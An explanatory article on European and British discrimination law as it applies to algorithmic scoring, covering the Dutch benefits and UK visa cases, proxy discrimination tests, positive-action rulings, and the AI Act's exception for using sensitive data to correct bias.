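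The financial regulator, FIN-FSA (2020), later urged other banks to take note of the decision. It reported that the tribunal had ruled out sex as a credit factor without exception, had found the use of language particularly objectionable, and would accept age as a factor mainly for young people. A bank is responsible even when it buys the score from someone else.

The case was easy in one respect, because the score used almost no information about the man himself. The tribunal also thought that nobody could infer a person's ability to repay from where they live, even statistically. That is doubtful, since default rates can differ between places, but the findings on sex and language did not depend on that view.

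### Nationality in a Dutch benefits model and a British visa tool

The Dutch tax authority used a model to pick out applications for childcare benefit that might contain errors or fraud. Until 2018, one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the risk score. Staff checked the riskiest applications by hand. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that using nationality in this way was discriminatory and broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data. The model was part of a larger scandal in which officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

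Data protection law suited the case because the EU's race directive does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality. The Court of Justice of the European Union also read "ethnic origin" narrowly in *Case C‑668/15* (2017). A Danish lender had required extra proof of identity from car-loan applicants whose driving licenses showed that they were born outside the EU and its close trading partners. The court found no ethnic discrimination, reasoning that a country of birth does not by itself establish a person's ethnic origin.

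British law counts nationality as part of race. From 2015 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a tool that sorted visa applications into green, amber and red. Nationality was an input, and the ministry kept a list of nationalities it considered risky. Officials examined red applications more closely and were more likely to refuse them. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool as race discrimination under the Equality Act. It also argued that the tool reinforced itself, because refusing more people of one nationality made that nationality look riskier.

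The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a hearing, so no court decided the case. It did not accept the charity's claims. The ministry might have had a defense that a bank lacks, because the Equality Act lets ministers authorize some differences in treatment by nationality in immigration decisions.

### When a race-blind model discriminates directly

Most lawyers treat bias in a race-blind model as indirect discrimination, which the model's owner may justify. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), argue that some common forms of bias are direct discrimination instead. If they are right, the owner usually has no defense, however well the model predicts.

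A model could discriminate directly by using a criterion that is inseparable from a protected attribute, as pension age was from sex in the Eastleigh pool case. British judges have also accepted that unconscious bias can make a manager's decision direct discrimination, so a model that learns to reproduce such decisions may discriminate directly too.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes two tests for inseparable criteria. The first, proxy capacity, is whether the model's inputs can stand in for the protected attribute. The second, proxy use, is whether the model relies on that capacity when it makes decisions. In the earlier example, 95 percent of the people with all four application-form entries belonged to group B. A model that gave the entries weight only because of their link to race would meet both tests. But it is unsettled how closely a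 proxy must match the protected attribute. The pension rule split people aged 60 to 64 perfectly by sex, whereas 5 percent of the people with all four entries belonged to group A.

Motive can also matter when a rule is neutral on its face. In a 2015 case from Bulgaria, the electricity company CHEZ had mounted its meters six or seven meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district and much lower elsewhere. The Court of Justice said this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin. By the same reasoning, a lender that marked down a neighborhood because of its residents' ethnic origin would be discriminating directly.

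### Corrections that are not positive action

Model builders in Europe also worry that a correction will count as positive action, the European term for affirmative action. The Court of Justice permits positive action only narrowly. In Kalanke (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man where women were underrepresented. It accepted a similar rule in Marschall (1997) because a man could still be chosen for reasons specific to him. In Abrahamsson (2000) it rejected a preference for a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

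Weerts and colleagues conclude in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that separate cutoffs for each group would usually fail these tests. At most, an employer might treat candidates whose scores differ by no more than 0.05 as equally qualified and prefer those from the underrepresented group. A woman who scored 0.90 could be chosen over a man who scored 0.92, but not over one who scored 0.97. Someone would also have to consider each candidate's circumstances, so a fully automatic preference would probably be unlawful.

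Their main argument, which parallels Kim's about American law, is that many corrections are not positive action, because the uncorrected model was never neutral. The records it was trained on may reflect past prejudice, or it may predict badly for a minority, and fixing either fault need not give anyone preferential treatment.

Even accurate predictions do not determine policy, so someone must decide how to use them. Austria's employment service gave less help to job seekers with the best prospects and to those with the worst, and described the system as objective. Sweden uses similar predictions to give more help to people with the worst prospects.

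Weerts and colleagues support their view with the case of the Dutch dating app Breeze, which asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute answered in 2023 that this would not be preferential treatment, and that Breeze had a duty to act. The opinion does not bind courts, but it goes beyond Kim's claim that such changes are permissible.

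The argument works best for targeted repairs, such as replacing a biased outcome measure. Using software to equalize selection rates relies on the assumption that biased records explain the whole gap. If they explain only part of it, the software overcorrects and may become positive action, and no one can tell from the data alone where that happens. Weerts and colleagues concede this, and they would not defend the lender's race column either. They think a weight that simply raises or lowers a group's scores would almost certainly be unequal treatment unless race has a causal link to the outcome.

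Lord Phillips's test in JFS might help a builder who uses race only in training. If the grounds of a decision are the criteria applied to the applicant, and the finished formula contains only income and debts, race is not one of the grounds. This defense does not depend on the builder's motive, unlike Scalia's argument against disparate impact, which does. It is less secure in the EU, because the judges in CHEZ considered the reasons behind a neutral measure.

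### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

The GDPR makes it difficult for a European lender to measure its racial gap because it generally prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin and certain other sensitive matters. The EU's AI Act created an exception to this prohibition in 2024, and *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) analyzes it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the exception is now in Article 4a.

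The EU AI Act's *Art. 4a AI Act* lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data exceptionally, and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that score people's credit or screen job applicants. The 2024 version set six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be good enough.
2. The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with strong security, such as replacing names with codes.
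3. Only authorized people have access, and the provider documents that access.
4. The provider does not pass the data to anyone else.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. The provider records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Article 4a still requires other data to be insufficient, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for this kind of processing. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026) from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to check training data for bias, to 2027 and 2028. A lender can therefore use the exception before the law requires it to check for bias.

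The exception covers checking and correcting a model. It does not let a lender enter an applicant's race when scoring that person, which would still be direct discrimination. The AI Act is not part of British law, but Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 makes a similar distinction. It lets organizations process data on ethnicity to monitor equal treatment, but not to make decisions about a particular person.
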